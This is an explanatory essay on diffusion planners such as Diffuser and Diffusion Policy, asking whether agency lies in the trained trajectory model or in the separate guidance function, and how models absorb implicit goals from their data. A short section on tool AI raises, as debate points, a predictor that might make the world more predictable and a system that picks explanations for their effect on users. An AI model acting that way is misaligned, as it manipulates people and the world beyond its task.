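# Where agency lies in a planner made of a trained trajectory model and a separate objective

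## How a trained trajectory model and a guidance function produce actions

A diffusion planner is a computer program that chooses actions, usually for a robot or a simulated body, by generating a whole course of action at once and carrying out the first part. It combines a neural network, trained on recordings of past behaviour to generate similar courses of action, with a separate score that makes the planner more likely to generate some courses of action than others. Engineers can change the score and keep the same network, so they can use one trained network for many tasks.

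Agency is roughly the capacity to act in pursuit of an outcome, and people disagree about where it lies in such a program. Some think the network only predicts and all the agency comes from the score. Others think the agent is the whole running system, whatever its parts are. The answer matters in practice because, if the objective is in a separate component, people might be able to audit, replace or remove it without changing anything else. Both views rest on claims about how the program works, so that needs explaining first.

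The original case is Diffuser, which Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) presented in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. They built it for offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn to collect reward from a fixed set of recorded experience, without further trial and error.

### The trajectory model

A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions over a fixed number of time steps. For a simulated walking robot, a state might list the angles and speeds of the joints, and an action the forces that the motors apply. Diffuser stores a trajectory as an array with one column per time step, states in the upper rows and actions in the lower:

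τ = [ s₀ s₁ … s_T ; a₀ a₁ … a_T ]

The array resembles a small image, and the network that fills it in is similar to those used in image generators. The plan covers 32 steps in the walking tasks and 384 in the largest maze.

Training works by noise prediction. The training program takes a recorded trajectory, picks a noise level i at random, and adds that much random noise ε to every entry. The network receives the corrupted array τⁱ and the level i, and has to output the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the real noise and its guess:

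L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖²

The superscript i is the noise level, and the subscript t is time in the world. The formula contains no reward and gives clumsy and skilful recordings equal weight.

To generate a trajectory, the program fills an array with noise. The network can recognise noise, so it can remove it a little at a time, over 20 rounds in the walking tasks and 100 in a block-stacking task. The result is a sample from p(τ), the model's distribution over trajectories, which is also called the prior because guidance will reweight it. The prior reflects both how the world responds to actions and which actions the recorded controllers tended to take. Those tendencies are why the block-stacking model builds towers even without guidance.

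Diffuser generates all the time steps of a plan together, whereas a conventional learned model predicts each state from the one before. Janner and colleagues point out that a planner cannot always work forwards like this, because the right next step towards a goal depends on where the plan has to end. Each round of denoising only makes neighbouring time steps consistent with each other, but many rounds together make the whole plan coherent. The model can therefore join pieces of different recordings. After training only on straight-line paths, it produced V-shaped ones by joining two paths where they crossed.

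### Reweighting the model's trajectories

Guidance changes which trajectories come out by sampling from a new distribution:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ)h(τ)

Here h(τ) is the guidance function, which assigns a non-negative number to each trajectory. ∝ means "proportional to". The two numbers for each trajectory are multiplied, and each product is divided by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

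Suppose a delivery robot can cross a building by three routes, A, B and C. The model, trained on earlier deliveries, gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The guidance function gives them weights 1, 2 and 8. The products are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 2.0, so the guided probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Route C has gone from the least likely to the most likely, but the robot still takes A or B 60% of the time. If the model gave a fourth route probability zero, its guided probability would also be zero, however large its weight.

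Usually h is exp(J), where J(τ) is the return, the total reward along the trajectory. The weights 1, 2 and 8 correspond to returns of about 0, 0.7 and 2.1. Engineers also set a guide scale α, which multiplies J. With α at zero, the robot takes the three routes with their original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With α at 2, the weights become 1, 4 and 64, and the robot takes route C 78 per cent of the time.

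The exponential comes from control as inference, an approach Levine (2018) set out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Ordinarily a planner searches for the actions with the highest reward. Control as inference instead gives each time step an artificial yes-or-no variable, O_t, which stands for "this step was optimal", and stipulates that its probability is the exponentiated reward: p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)). Planning then means inferring which trajectory probably occurred, given that every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, a trajectory's probability is proportional to its prior probability times exp(J), which is the formula above. The stipulation only makes sense for rewards of zero or less, as Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) note in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but one can subtract a constant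 from any bounded reward and the constant cancels (for example, dividing 1, 2 and 8 by 8 leaves the routes' probabilities the same). Levine warns that the method favours risk where the world is partly random. A gamble that returns 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise gets about twice the weight of a certain −3, though its average is −9. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) also argues that conditioning on the artificial variable is not valid inference about which actions are in fact optimal, so "optimal" here should be read as little more than a label for a weighting scheme.

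### The planning algorithm, line by line

Diffuser's guided planning runs as follows.

1. Observe the current state s of the environment.
2. Fill the whole array with random noise. This is τᴺ, where N is the number of denoising rounds.
3. Pass the noisy array to the trajectory model, which returns μ, a slightly cleaner array.
4. Compute the gradient of J at μ. The gradient has one number for each entry of the array, giving the rate at which the return would rise if that entry rose. Shift μ in that direction by αΣ∇J(μ), where Σ is the variance of the noise at this round.
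5. Draw the next array at random from a normal distribution centred on the shifted μ.
6. Overwrite the first state of the plan with s, so that the plan begins where the robot is.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until all N rounds are done.
8. Execute the first action of the finished plan, then go back to step 1.

The replanning loop is the cycle from observation to action and back. Janner and colleagues sped it up by partly re-noising the previous plan and starting the next one from there, with only a modest loss of performance.

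The model and the guidance function alternate N times while producing each plan, rather than the model proposing finished plans and the guidance function picking one. The guidance function's gradient shifts the partly denoised plan towards higher return, and the next round of denoising brings it back towards something that resembles the recorded trajectories. Janner and colleagues also tried using the trained model as a plain simulator inside a conventional trajectory optimiser, which did no better than random. They take this as a sign that Diffuser's success comes from coupling modelling with planning. This is only one comparison, but it is some evidence against treating the model as a general-purpose forecaster that could be used with any planner.

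The algorithm samples only approximately from p(τ)h(τ), so a real planner only roughly matches the figures 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The score applies to finished plans, but the plan is still noisy during denoising. The correct nudge depends on the average of h over all the clean plans that the noisy one might become, and that average is intractable. *Non-Prehensile Multi-Object Placement with Mobile Robots via Diffusion-Based Trajectory Planning* (2026) instead scores a single best estimate of the clean plan. Diffuser trains J on noisy trajectories and evaluates it at μ. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier guidance methods would not converge to the exact answer even with unlimited data and model capacity, and propose training a network to predict the correct nudge.

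### Who or what supplies each part

| Part | Where it comes from in Diffuser |
|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | Earlier controllers, such as a program that steered between random points in a maze, or a symbolic planner that stacked blocks |
| Trajectory model | Noise-prediction training on those recordings |
| Rewards | The designers of the task |
| Guidance function | A second trained network, a hand-written formula or a fixed goal, depending on the task |
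| Guide scale, plan length, number of rounds | The engineers' settings |
| Current state | The environment |
| Sampler and replanning loop | Ordinary program code |

A separately supplied guidance function can itself be a trained network. In Diffuser's walking tasks, J is a second neural network, built like the first half of the trajectory model but with a single number as output. Janner and colleagues trained it on the same trajectories as the model, adding only the reward attached to each one. This arrangement is common. For block stacking, they combined two guides. One was a classifier, trained on the same demonstrations, that recognised a finished stack, and the other was a one-line formula that penalised any lack of contact between the robot arm and the block during the first 64 steps. A person can tell what the formula favours by reading it, but cannot do this with the classifier or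 J. All three are external to the trajectory model in the sense that an engineer can remove them.

### Other ways of putting an objective in

An objective can also be supplied from outside without a gradient. If the task is to reach a place, the program can write the goal state into the last column of the array after every round, just as it writes the current state into the first, and the model fills in the columns between. This is called inpainting, after the repair of missing patches in pictures. In the formula, h becomes zero for every trajectory that misses the goal. If someone fixes the loading bay as a point on the plan and only route C passes it, route C gets all the probability. The objective here is a set of coordinates, and there is no return predictor. In the maze tasks, Janner and colleagues ran the finished plan from start to end without replanning, so not every diffusion planner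 uses the loop in step 8.

A planner can also draw a batch of unguided plans, score them all, and execute the best. This is the only method that matches the picture of a model that proposes plans and a scorer that picks one. In the three-route case, a batch of ten contains route C about 65 per cent of the time, and a batch of fifty more than 99 per cent. Selection from a large batch therefore almost always executes route C, whereas reweighting leaves its probability at 0.4 however often one samples.

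Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models on standard offline tasks. Selecting among unguided plans worked best overall and fell slightly behind only in a simulated kitchen. They tentatively suggest that the maze recordings contained plenty of near-optimal behaviour, so the best plan in a batch was already good, while most of the kitchen recordings were mediocre. If that is right, a good part of the planner's competence was already in the recordings before any plan was scored. The scorer was again a network trained on the same data as the trajectory model. The plans contained only states, and a third network inferred the action that would lead from the current state to the next planned one.

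A planner can also combine these methods. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that guides several candidates by gradient, selects the one with the highest predicted return, and replans at every step. Particle methods, covered in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), lie in between. They keep a set of partly denoised samples and resample them each round according to their estimated value.

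The two-part design is still in use. Yu, Cai and Xu (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Mode Guidance for Controllable Diffusion-Based Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, trained a model solely on the trajectories of single robots, then coordinated several robots by adding a hand-written cost C only at sampling time. C penalizes excessive speed, too little clearance from obstacles, distance from the goal, collisions between robots and jagged paths, and exp(−C) serves as h. The separation is about as clean as any in the field, since no training example contained a second robot. Foffano and colleagues instead use the guided trajectories to train a separate policy, a network that maps states to actions, and this policy chooses the actions. They adopted a different score partly because adding up rewards over a short generated window makes guidance short-sighted. It steers toward a plan that does well for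 three steps and then misses a large reward just beyond the window.

Some diffusion planners have no external objective of this kind. The best-known is Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* They label each recorded trajectory with its return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and train the model to generate trajectories given the label. At run time the user sets the label to 1. In each round, the program runs the network once with the label and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the outputs. The user can still choose the label, but the network's weights now encode what counts as a high-return trajectory, and there is no separate J to inspect or remove.

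A trajectory model with an external guide may still have been trained to favour reward. In *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, Zhang and Guo (2026) multiply each recording's training error by its normalised return, so that successful recordings count for more. They also add a training term that pushes up the predicted reward of the trajectories the model generates, and they guide sampling with a reward model. If that guide were switched off, the trajectory model would still favour reward because of its training.

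## The argument that goals enter only through the guidance function

Janner and colleagues wanted to train Diffuser once and then use it for tasks that nobody had in mind during training, so they kept reward out of the trajectory model. Diffuser, they write, contains information about "both environment dynamics and behaviors", but "it is independent of reward function". They do not discuss agency, but their statement suggests an argument about where it lies:

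1. Training teaches the trajectory model only to predict what recorded trajectories look like.
2. That training uses no reward.
3. One trained model can serve opposed goals without retraining.
4. Changing the guidance function changes which goal the planner pursues.
5. Therefore the planner's agency lies in the guidance function.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the noise-prediction formula, which has no term for reward. Premise 2 is true of Diffuser but not of every diffusion planner. Zhang and Guo's planner gives successful recordings more weight in training, and Decision Diffuser learns from recordings labelled with their returns. Premise 1 is less certain than it looks, because a network that learns to predict purposeful behaviour may also learn some of the purposes behind it.

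The evidence for premises 3 and 4 is good. In one set of maze tests with a fixed goal, Diffuser averaged 119.5 on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. Janner and colleagues then moved the goal to a random place at the start of every episode. Using the same network and changing only the goal coordinates that the program writes into the plan, Diffuser averaged 129.4. They also tested implicit Q-learning, which uses rewards to learn which actions tend to lead to good results. Even after they adapted it to varying goals, its average fell from 47.0 with the fixed goal to 16.9 with random goals.

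Block stacking gives similar evidence. A single model scored 45.6 out of 100 on stacking blocks in a specified order and 58.9 on rearranging blocks to match a given layout. Only the guidance function differed between the tasks. Two competing methods scored zero on both.

### Selecting among unguided plans

The argument seems strongest for planners that select among unguided plans, because the model finishes those plans before anything scores them. With gradient guidance, the guidance function alters the plan in every denoising round, so it's hard to tell which part of the planner produced which feature.

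Lu and colleagues built their best planner this way. The program fixes the first state and generates 50 plans by default. A critic, a network trained to predict the discounted total of future reward, scores each plan, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. The critic does not influence the denoising, so it never has to score a partly denoised plan and can train on clean recordings alone.

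The delivery robot shows why this helps the argument. When the guidance function gives route C a weight of 8 and route A a weight of 1, the robot takes C only 40% of the time. With those weights swapped, it takes A 87% of the time, because the trained model already makes A more likely. If a critic instead picks from 50 plans, the robot takes the route the critic ranks highest almost every time, whether that is A or C, so the model's bias towards A has almost no effect.

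The table gives the average scores that Lu and colleagues report. "Return label" is Decision Diffuser's method. The first three rows show each method's best average over several planning strides (the stride is the number of time steps between consecutive planned states).

| Tasks | Selection | Return label | Gradient guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 163.6 | 93.5 | 127.3 | 58.8 |
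| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 83.2 | 57.1 | 71.3 | 68.3 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 83.8 | 88.6 | 62.3 | 64.5 |
| Robotic hand | 69.5 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 60.9 |

Selection came first in three of the four groups, even though its competitors had the advantage of tuning. Lu and colleagues tuned the strength of gradient guidance separately for each task, and both the strength and the label for the return-label method. Selection has no such setting. They list reward-based weighting of the training data only for a separate group of walking tasks, so premise 2 appears to hold for the models in the table. A planner can therefore do very well when reward enters only through a critic that compares finished plans, and not in training the trajectory model or generating the plans.

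The last column supports the argument less well. Without guidance, the robotic hand still averaged 60.9, against 69.5 with selection. When the recordings came from experts, unguided plans scored between 103.7 and 106.8 on all four of the hand's tasks. Selection raised the door-opening score by only one point, to 104.7, but raised the hammering score from 105.7 to 125.8. The difference is largest in the point maze, where the score was 58.8 without guidance and 163.6 with it, and where the recorded controller had wandered between random locations. So the critic added most where the recordings had no common goal. When the recordings came from experts at the task, it still helped, sometimes substantially, but unguided plans already reached most of the guided score.

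### Tool AI, cost modules and Scientist AI

Several people have defended designs that separate prediction from goals, though none quite reaches conclusion 5. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made one such case in 2012, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the goals of future AI, for assuming that an advanced AI would have to be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can take or ignore.

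Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while an agent executes the action. He thought it likely, though he was not highly confident, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions before executing any. If programmers can isolate those steps, they can leave out the execution.

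Karnofsky's two programs use the same scoring, so on his account the scoring can't be what makes one of them an agent. If the delivery robot's planner only sent its finished plan to a dispatcher's screen, it would be a tool, even with its guidance function intact. Karnofsky's case supports the idea that engineers can usefully take a planner apart, but not the idea that the scorer is the part with the agency.

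Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already argued against an AI that just answers questions. Karnofsky quotes him as saying that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think", because good answers are a very small fraction of the possible outputs. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky added that a program that displays plans and one that carries them out would be similar inside. Neither could check every possible action in a hard problem, so the answer would depend partly on the score and partly on which answers the search could easily find.

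In a diffusion planner, the trajectory model largely determines which plans are easy to find, and its contribution can be roughly estimated. Specifying a plan of 32 moves, each in one of four directions, takes 64 yes-or-no choices. A critic that picks one plan out of 50 accounts for fewer than six of them (log₂ 50 is about 5.6), and the trajectory model and the random noise it starts from account for the rest. Some of that remainder is only chance variation between equally good plans, so this count does not measure intelligence. But it does show that a critic can determine the destination while contributing little to the route.

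Yudkowsky also objected that reporting a plan involves its own choices. A program that searches for the explanation that will give its user the most accurate beliefs is already selecting outputs for their effect on a person. The objection is weak for a program that prints a route on a map, but much stronger for a system whose plans are too complicated for anyone to check, because people would have to act on the explanation.

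Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an architecture, proposed by LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that puts goals in a component of their own. It has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts future states, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a short-term memory keeps track of states and costs. A cost module outputs one number for how bad a state is. Part of that cost is hard-wired, and the rest comes from a trainable critic that predicts future hard-wired costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

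LeCun describes the cost module as "where basic behavioral drives and intrinsic motivations reside", which is close to premise 4. But Meta AI uses the word "agent" for the whole system, and the actor, not the cost module, searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost. The world model is also not strictly separate from the objective. The configurator may change the world model's parameters to suit the task, so the same model need not serve every goal unchanged. The cost's gradient can also pass back through the other modules for learning as well as planning, and a world model trained that way would depend on the objective.

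LeCun chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. Brown University (2026) quotes him defining a world model as "a predictive system" that takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published interview, he says that planning also requires a target state and an optimisation procedure to find the actions that lead there. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) uses the term more loosely and describes the world models themselves as choosing the best actions. The argument fits LeCun's definition better than it fits Diffuser. A model that only predicts the result of a given action does not rank actions. Diffuser's model also generates the actions, and is more likely to generate those that the recorded controllers took, so it does part of the job that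 LeCun gives to the actor.

LeCun hopes that this kind of design will be safer. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he expects future systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails and so be safe by construction. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asks for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasts this with fine-tuning language models. These statements describe what he wants to build, but they are not evidence that a separate cost module would make a system safe.

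In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed leaving the objective out altogether. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data, use them to give probabilistic answers to questions, and have no goals of its own. Bengio launched an organisation called LawZero that June. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, its aim is an honest AI that can also serve as a guardrail for other systems. The proposal relies on something like the first half of the argument, that a system which only predicts is not an agent. It doesn't need the claim that adding an objective would put the agency in the objective.

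A predictor can easily become a guidance function when it is used as a guardrail. Suppose a predictor estimates a 5% chance that the delivery robot will hit someone on route B, and the program rejects any route with a risk above 1%. Then h is zero for B, and the robot takes A about 86% of the time and C about 14%. The predictor has no goal here, and people chose the threshold, but the predictor's output now helps determine where the robot goes.

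Gwern raises a different worry, that a question-answering system rewarded for accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable, since questions about it would then be easier to answer. Diffuser can't do this during training, because its outputs can't change the recordings it learns from. In this respect, premise 1 is better supported for Diffuser than for a predictor that keeps learning while people act on its answers.

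### Choosing the goal and pursuing it

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, conclusion 5 follows only if we add the premise that agency lies in whichever part one can change in order to change the goal. The maze tests make this premise hard to believe. In those tests the guidance function amounts to a pair of coordinates, and changing them changes where the planner tries to go, but nobody would call a pair of coordinates an agent. The premise would also place the agency in the engineer who typed the coordinates, since a different engineer might have typed different ones. Someone could accept that and treat the planner as the engineer's instrument, but then the agency is still not in the guidance function.

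In the walking tasks, the guidance function J is a neural network that learned to evaluate whole courses of action by predicting the rewards of recorded trajectories. A defender might cite it to argue that coordinates are a special case, but if training only to predict shows that the trajectory model has no agency, it shows the same about J. J differs from the trajectory model in how the planner uses it. The sampler shifts each partly denoised plan in the direction that raises J's output. If the program only displayed that output beside each plan, J would still forecast reward, but nothing would pursue that reward.

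A guidance function also cannot produce behaviour by itself. Given random noise, J only returns a number. Something else has to generate a plan that the robot can carry out, and accurate prediction of the world may not be enough for that. In the fixed-goal mazes, Janner and colleagues compared Diffuser with MPPI, a conventional planner that tries random variations on a sequence of actions and favours the better ones. MPPI had the true dynamics of the maze, so it made no prediction errors, yet it averaged 16.2 against Diffuser's 119.5. The comparison is imperfect because Diffuser received the goal as a fixed point in its plan, while MPPI had to search for a reward that exists only at the goal. Still, MPPI could not reliably reach the goal even with an objective and a perfect simulator. Diffuser's trajectory model also supplied information about which long sequences of actions are coherent.

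Philosophers have long divided the sources of human action in a similar way. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that some passion has to supply the end. Michael Smith's 1987 article *The Humean Theory of Motivation* defends a modern version, in which people act because they desire an outcome and believe that the action will bring it about. For example, someone sets off for a café to get coffee only if they want coffee and have some idea how to get it.

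If the trajectory model corresponds to belief and the guidance function to desire, this account counts against conclusion 5. Belief and desire are both needed to produce an action, and the person who has them is the one who acts. The account agrees with premise 4 insofar as desire has the special role of supplying the end. Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, reject the account and think that reasoning can sometimes motivate a person without any prior desire. That would not help conclusion 5, since it would make the part that resembles desire less necessary.

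The comparison with belief and desire is also inexact. Smith distinguishes them by what happens when they conflict with the facts. A belief that the shop is open tends to disappear when the person finds it shut, while a desire for it to be open tends to persist and disposes the person to try to get it opened. J resembles a belief during training, when the program adjusts it to match recorded returns, and a desire during planning, when the program adjusts the plan to score higher on J. The trajectory model is like a belief in that it captures how the world responds to actions, but it also generates the actions that the recorded controllers tended to take, which is more like habit.

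A weaker conclusion still holds. When a trajectory model can reach several goals, the guidance function selects which one the planner pursues. The maze and block-stacking results support this directly, and it is enough to explain why engineers can give one network many tasks. How far it extends depends on the model. If the delivery robot's model generated a fourth route only once in a thousand plans, about 5% of 50-plan batches would contain that route. In the other 95%, the planner would have to use A, B or C, even if the critic gave a high score only to the fourth route.

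## Goals that the trained model takes from its data

A guidance function can only favour plans that the trajectory model can generate, so the planner's behaviour also depends on what those plans have in common. Suppose every recording of the delivery robot ends at the loading bay, because its drivers were delivering parcels there. The model then gives nearly all its probability to routes that end at the bay. If engineers removed the guidance function, which amounts to setting h to 1 for every trajectory, the robot would still go to the bay.

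A model trained on those recordings may learn the drivers' aim of reaching the bay, as well as their habits and how the world responds to actions. Noise-prediction training does not separate the three, because each recording shows all of them at once. Telling habit from aim requires changing the situation. If a cleaner blocks the usual corridor, a model that has learned only the drivers' habits won't necessarily generate another route to the bay, but one that has learned their aim would generate routes there through corridors they seldom used.

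An implicit objective is a tendency, learned from the training data, for the trajectory model's plans to lead to certain outcomes. A model can have one whether or not anything inside the network represents those outcomes.

### Stacking blocks without guidance

One task run by Janner and colleagues clearly shows such a tendency. They trained Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations by PDDLStream, a program that plans robot movements by symbolic reasoning. The robot then had to build the tallest tower of blocks it could. They used no guidance function and only sampled from the trained model. Diffuser scored 58.7, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a perfectly executed stack scores 100. The same network had almost the same score when a guidance function guided it in rearranging blocks.

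Two offline reinforcement learning methods learned from the same demonstrations, with a reward of one for each successful placement. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 24.4, and the other scored zero. So the planner, which had no objective supplied from outside, built better towers than the two methods that had one. If a goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about, this planner had a goal that did not come from a guidance function.

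The score is not enough to tell whether the model learned the demonstrator's aim or only its habits. A model could do fairly well by repeating movements it was trained on from familiar starting positions. Janner and colleagues point out that a robot partway through a stack drifts into arrangements missing from the training data, so pure repetition would probably fail. However, the experiment did not test what the robot would do if a block were knocked out of place.

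The maze recordings had random destinations, so a model can learn from them how to cross a maze, and even that trips tend to head somewhere, without learning to favor any particular place. This would explain why guidance made much more difference in the maze than after training on expert recordings.

The strength of an implicit objective can therefore be compared with a return. If 95% of the delivery robot's unguided plans end at the loading bay and 5% at the car park, the guidance function h must weight the car park 19 times as heavily to make the two equally likely. If h = exp(J), the return J must be about 2.9 higher for the car park.

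### What the failed optimiser test shows

Diffuser fails when a conventional optimiser uses it only as a simulator. Janner and colleagues conclude from this that its success doesn't come from more accurate predictions of what a given sequence of actions will do.

A model with no goals and poor predictions would fail in the same way, so the failure is not evidence that the model has goals. It also doesn't show that Diffuser predicts poorly for the actions in its recordings, because conventional optimisers tend to exploit a learned model's mistakes. An action whose results the model wrongly predicts to be excellent looks like the best one available. Janner and colleagues report the outcome in one sentence, without scores, so it is weak evidence on its own.

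A small mathematical case helps explain how a model could predict a demonstrator well and still be useless to an optimiser. It comes from Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*. Let the state of the world change according to

s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t

plus some random noise, and let the demonstrator always choose the action a_t = −K s_t. The best prediction of the demonstrator's action t′ steps from now is then

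−K (A − BK)^{t′} s_t

If A = B = 1, K = 0.5, the state starts at 8 and there is no noise, the demonstrator's actions are −4, −2 and −1, and the state goes from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1. Predicting the later actions requires knowing how the state will have changed by then. Chi and colleagues conclude that a program must implicitly learn how the relevant part of the world works in order to perfectly copy behaviour that depends on the state.

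But A and B appear in the formula only as A − BK, which describes how the world changes when this demonstrator chooses the actions. A program could learn A − BK exactly and still be unable to predict the result of an action that the demonstrator never takes. MPPI's search depends on such predictions.

The same case shows how a program can pursue an aim without representing it. The demonstrator drives the state towards zero, but the program has learned only the number 0.5 about the demonstrator. If someone shoves the state to −6, the copied rule still gives an action of +3, which moves the state back towards zero. Nor does that number determine what the demonstrator was optimising. If the demonstrator had balanced distance from zero against effort, doubling the weight on both would have produced the same K.

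### Robots that only imitate

Diffusion Policy, Chi and colleagues' controller, is also trained by noise prediction, but it has no reward or guidance function. The network receives recent camera images and generates a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out some of them (eight worked best for most of the simulated tasks), then the network generates another sequence from new images. Unlike Diffuser, Diffusion Policy generates only actions, not the states they lead to.

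Chi and colleagues trained the model on recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. With 136 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, the robot succeeded in 95% of trials, where success meant covering the target at least as well as the worst human demonstration. The best versions of two older imitation methods succeeded in 20% and 0% of trials on the same task. The robot also turned a mug upside down with the handle pointing left in 90% of trials, poured sauce onto pizza dough in 79%, and spread the sauce in 100%. With two arms, it used a hand-cranked egg beater successfully in 55% of trials, unrolled a mat in 75%, and folded a shirt in 75%.

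The experimenters also disturbed the robot in a way that can distinguish a habit from a goal. When they shifted the block during the robot's final adjustments, it began pushing from the opposite side. Later they moved the block after the robot had finished pushing and was heading to its parking area. The robot turned round and pushed the block back onto the target, although no demonstration had shown this. In the mug task, it picked the mug up again after dropping it, which it had not seen done either.

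The network receives only the latest images, and a block that someone has just moved looks much like one at the start of a demonstration, so the robot could push it back without any information that its earlier work had been undone. Still, if a robot pushes every misplaced block to the target, from whichever side is needed, it makes little practical difference whether we call this a habit or an aim.

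The failures are a better reason for caution. After missing its grasp on the mat, the robot sometimes got stuck repeating the same motion. In the shirt task, it sometimes kept adjusting a shirt it had already folded, whereas someone who wanted a folded shirt would have stopped. The robot's tendency towards the right outcome appears to be real but inconsistent. The block disturbances come from a single episode outside the main trials, so they don't show how often the robot would recover.

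Later robot models use the same approach on a larger scale. In 2024, the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which it trained on demonstrations from several kinds of robot. π0 generates actions by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. A written instruction selects the task, much as goal coordinates select a destination in the maze, but no separate function scores the actions.

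### Training with the wrong reward

These robots had no outside objective that could conflict with their data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when there is one. They replaced the reward at every step in standard sets of recordings with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. They then trained ordinary offline reinforcement learning programs on the altered recordings and measured how well each performed the original task.

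None of the five algorithms in the study is a diffusion planner. ATAC, PSPI, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and CQL learn to estimate future reward and favour actions with high estimates, while avoiding, to varying degrees, actions that the data do not cover. Decision Transformer learns to predict the actions in recordings labelled with their returns, which makes it the closest of the five to Decision Diffuser. The study used 15 sets of recordings from three simulated walking bodies and 15 from robot-arm tasks, and took about 16,000 training runs.

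The table gives ATAC's scores on five of the walking sets, averaged over ten training runs. The hopper has one leg and the walker has two. Both can fall over, which ends the episode. The cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. "Imitation" means copying the recorded actions without using rewards.

| Recordings | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
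| Hopper, mediocre controller | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many controllers | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, mediocre controller | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Cheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The strangest result is in the top row, where ATAC moved the hopper forward better with the negated reward than with the true one, and far better than the controller it had learned from. The true reward favours staying upright and moving forward, so negating it penalises both. The hopper also stayed upright longer with the negated reward. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, and ATAC's lasted 808 with the true reward and 998 with the negated one, out of a possible 1,000.

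Some results with robot arms were similar. On a peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward. On a drawer-opening task, however, ATAC succeeded 72% of the time with the true reward but only 35% with zero reward, and imitation beat both with 88%.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by combining a property of the algorithms with a property of the recordings. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning that they assign low value to actions whose results the data do not cover. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even if nobody programmed a constraint:

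maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here π is the policy, V_r̃(π) is its expected total of the altered reward, and V_c(π) is its expected total cost, where the cost c is 1 for any state-action pair absent from the data and 0 otherwise. So the algorithm seeks reward only among policies that stay within the data over the long term. They call this tendency "survival instinct", though it need not involve anything like a wish to survive.

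When a hopper falls, its recording stops, so the data do not cover what comes afterwards. Suppose a pessimistic algorithm assigns a value of −100 to anything the data do not cover. With zero reward, staying up is worth 0 and falling is worth −100. With the negated reward, staying up for a whole episode might be worth −30, while an early fall might be worth −105, made up of −5 before the fall and −100 for leaving the data. Staying up therefore has the higher value under both rewards. The recorded hoppers that stayed up longest also tended to travel well, so staying inside the data produces good forward movement too.

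Li and colleagues call recordings positively biased if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also does well on the true task, whichever of the wrong rewards it learned from. More exactly, a policy π's loss, V_r(π*) − V_r(π), where π* is the best policy for the true reward r, has to stay below a small number ε plus an amount that shrinks as π comes closer to solving the constrained problem. Skilled demonstrators can produce this bias, and so can poor ones if someone stops the recording whenever things go wrong.

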